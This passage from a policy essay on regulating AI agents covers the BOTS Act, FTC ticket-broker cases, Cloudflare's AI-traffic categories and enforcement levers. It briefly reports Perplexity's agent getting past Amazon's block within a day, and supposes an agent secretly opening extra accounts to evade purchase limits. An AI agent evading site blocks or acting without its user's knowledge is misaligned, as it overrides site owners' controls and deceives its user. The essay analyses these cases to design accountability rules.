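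One signal fared better partly because of the penalties and partly because the law settled what the signal means, which the companies involved with Do Not Track had failed to do in years of meetings. A few settlements show that a regulator can enforce a one-line signal if the law gives it a definite meaning, but they don't establish how many sites comply.

Enforcement is also easier because the duty falls on websites. An investigator can switch on the signal, visit an online shop and check whether the page still sends data to advertisers. With a permission manifest, the site sends the signal and the agent has to obey it, so an enforcer would first have to find out which company's agent made a request.

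### The BOTS Act

In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 already makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchasing limits or order-of-purchase rules. It also bars people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so the shop's 1,000-seat hall would qualify if it were in the United States. Britain has had similar regulations since 2018 against using software to exceed ticket limits for profit.

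The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the Act, but for years they rarely did. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

In March 2025 the president ordered the FTC to enforce the law more rigorously. That August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over 379,776 tickets bought from Ticketmaster in just over a year. The broker paid almost $57 million for them and resold some for about $64 million. According to the FTC, the broker used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, some of them fictitious, and software to disguise its IP addresses. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts.

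In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its ticket limits and profited by helping them resell the tickets. The case matters for agent interfaces because it targets the site. A site that publishes a four-seat limit and quietly lets its best customers' agents ignore it may be as much at fault as the agents.

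The Act wouldn't stop an ordinary customer's agent from buying two tickets. It covers evading limits, whether by a person or a program, so it avoids the Amazon case's questions of whether the agent "accessed" the shop and whether the shop may ban agents in general.

It has gaps, though. A tout who holds 1,000 seats and buys none may not have broken a purchasing limit, so the shop should include limits on holds in its published purchasing rules and enforce them on the server. A limit that exists only in a permission manifest probably isn't a "technological control", for much the same reason that robots.txt wasn't one in *Ziff Davis*. It is also unclear who circumvents the control when a provider's agent opens a second account without telling its user, so a law written for agents should hold the provider responsible for evasion that it designed or failed to stop after a warning.

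### Cloudflare's categories and defaults

A network company can act without any of these legal questions being settled. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that all its customers could manage AI traffic in three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Default for new domains from 15 September 2026 |
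|---|---|---|
| Search | Collecting or indexing content to answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Acting for a person, usually in real time, including chat fetchers and agents that drive a browser | Blocked on pages that display ads |
| Training | Collecting content to train or fine-tune a model | Blocked on pages that display ads |

Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* explains that a site owner can block each category of bot everywhere, block it only on pages with ads, or allow it. A crawler with several purposes is subject to the strictest setting that applies to any of them. Lee and Becker name Googlebot, BingBot and Applebot as crawlers that combine search with training, so a site that blocks training will block them too unless its owner has opted out of the change. This puts pressure on their operators to use separate crawlers for search and training, which robots.txt did not do.

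Cloudflare also changed its "Verified" label for bots. The label used to get a bot into sites by default, but now a verified bot can get in only if the site allows its category. Operators have to represent themselves honestly and not abuse the access they get. Cloudflare says that a bot caught ignoring a site's stated limits on reusing its content will lose the label and that sites will then stop letting it in. Losing the label could harm an operator that depends on wide access more than a fine would.

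Cloudflare's defaults fit a ticket shop poorly. If a small theatre joins Cloudflare and its event listings carry an ad, Cloudflare will block recognised agents from reading the listings but not from the checkout, which has no ads. This blocks the safest of the four tools, search_events, but not the risky ones. Cloudflare's reasoning is that an ad suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page. The rule protects advertising income but has little to do with what an agent might do on the page. Cloudflare has a separate category, Transact, for checkout actions, but it isn't among the three that every customer can set.

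### Speed, reach and private power

Network operators can act much faster than courts. Amazon sent its letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, and more than nine months later the only ruling it had was on a temporary order. The ticket shop needs an answer within the ten minutes that a ticket hold lasts. A network operator can refuse the very next request, and can do this for thousands of small sites that couldn't afford a lawsuit.

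But a site can only block agents it can recognise, so blocking works best against agents that identify themselves, which are often the ones the site has least reason to fear. Perplexity got past Amazon's block in less than a day, and a theatre has far fewer engineers than Amazon. A court order binds a company even when its software could get past a block.

The greater concern is a network company's power as a gatekeeper. Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing side can appeal, whereas Cloudflare has customers who want to keep bots out and sells them tools for managing bots and charging them for access. It may well use its power sensibly, but a blind theatregoer whose agent can no longer read a theatre's listings doesn't know there is a setting to complain about.

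Lee and Becker acknowledge part of this problem. They write that their measures may help only those in a position to be identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They also promise tools that let operators check how Cloudflare has classified them.

More safeguards would be reasonable for a company of this size. It should tell a refused agent which rule it broke, decide appeals within a few days and publish how many blocks it reverses. It should also let an agent's users report a wrongful block, since they can't buy a ticket when their agent is blocked. A regulator would be too slow to decide about individual agents, but it could check these procedures.

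### Which levers suit which duties

| Lever | Whom it binds | How someone detects a breach | Who can act | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Customers who accept the shop's terms, and providers that have agreed to them | The shop compares its logs with the terms | The shop, or a customer whom the shop has misled | Agents, if the provider is a party |
| Statute | Everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed | Regulators test sites, follow up complaints and demand records | Regulators, and private claimants where the law allows it | Sites, and serious evasion by agents |
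| Procurement | A supplier that wants the sale | The buyer tests the product before paying | The buyer | Sites, through their booking software |
| Default settings | Sites and agents that keep the settings they were given | Researchers compare published files and test access | The platform or network company, and any owner who changes the setting | Both |
| Blocking | Agents that the site or network can recognise | Software checks signatures, addresses and request rates | The site or its network company, at once | Agents |

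Rules for agents need quick enforcement because an agent can do damage in seconds and its provider may be in another country. A shop should rely first on server limits and blocks. It should use a contract with the provider to cover what it can't see, such as whether the agent asked its user before buying. Providers that want a higher rate limit have a reason to sign. Statutes should be reserved for deliberate evasion, as in the BOTS Act, because investigations are slow and most violations are mistakes.

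Statutes and procurement are the best ways to enforce the rules on sites. A site stays at a known address, so a regulator can test its tools repeatedly, as Britain's monitors do for accessibility. A regulator can also act on false claims about a product, as the FTC did against accessiBe. Customers are unlikely to be able to negotiate a contract with a ticket shop, but a theatre choosing booking software can refuse to pay until the search_events tool returns the full price.

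Providers also have one quick way to enforce the rules against sites. If a shop's tool keeps leaving out the booking fee, the provider can have its agent stop using the tool and read the price from the page instead. The shop could lose sales the same afternoon, so the provider should tell it about the fault and give it a way to have the tool retested.
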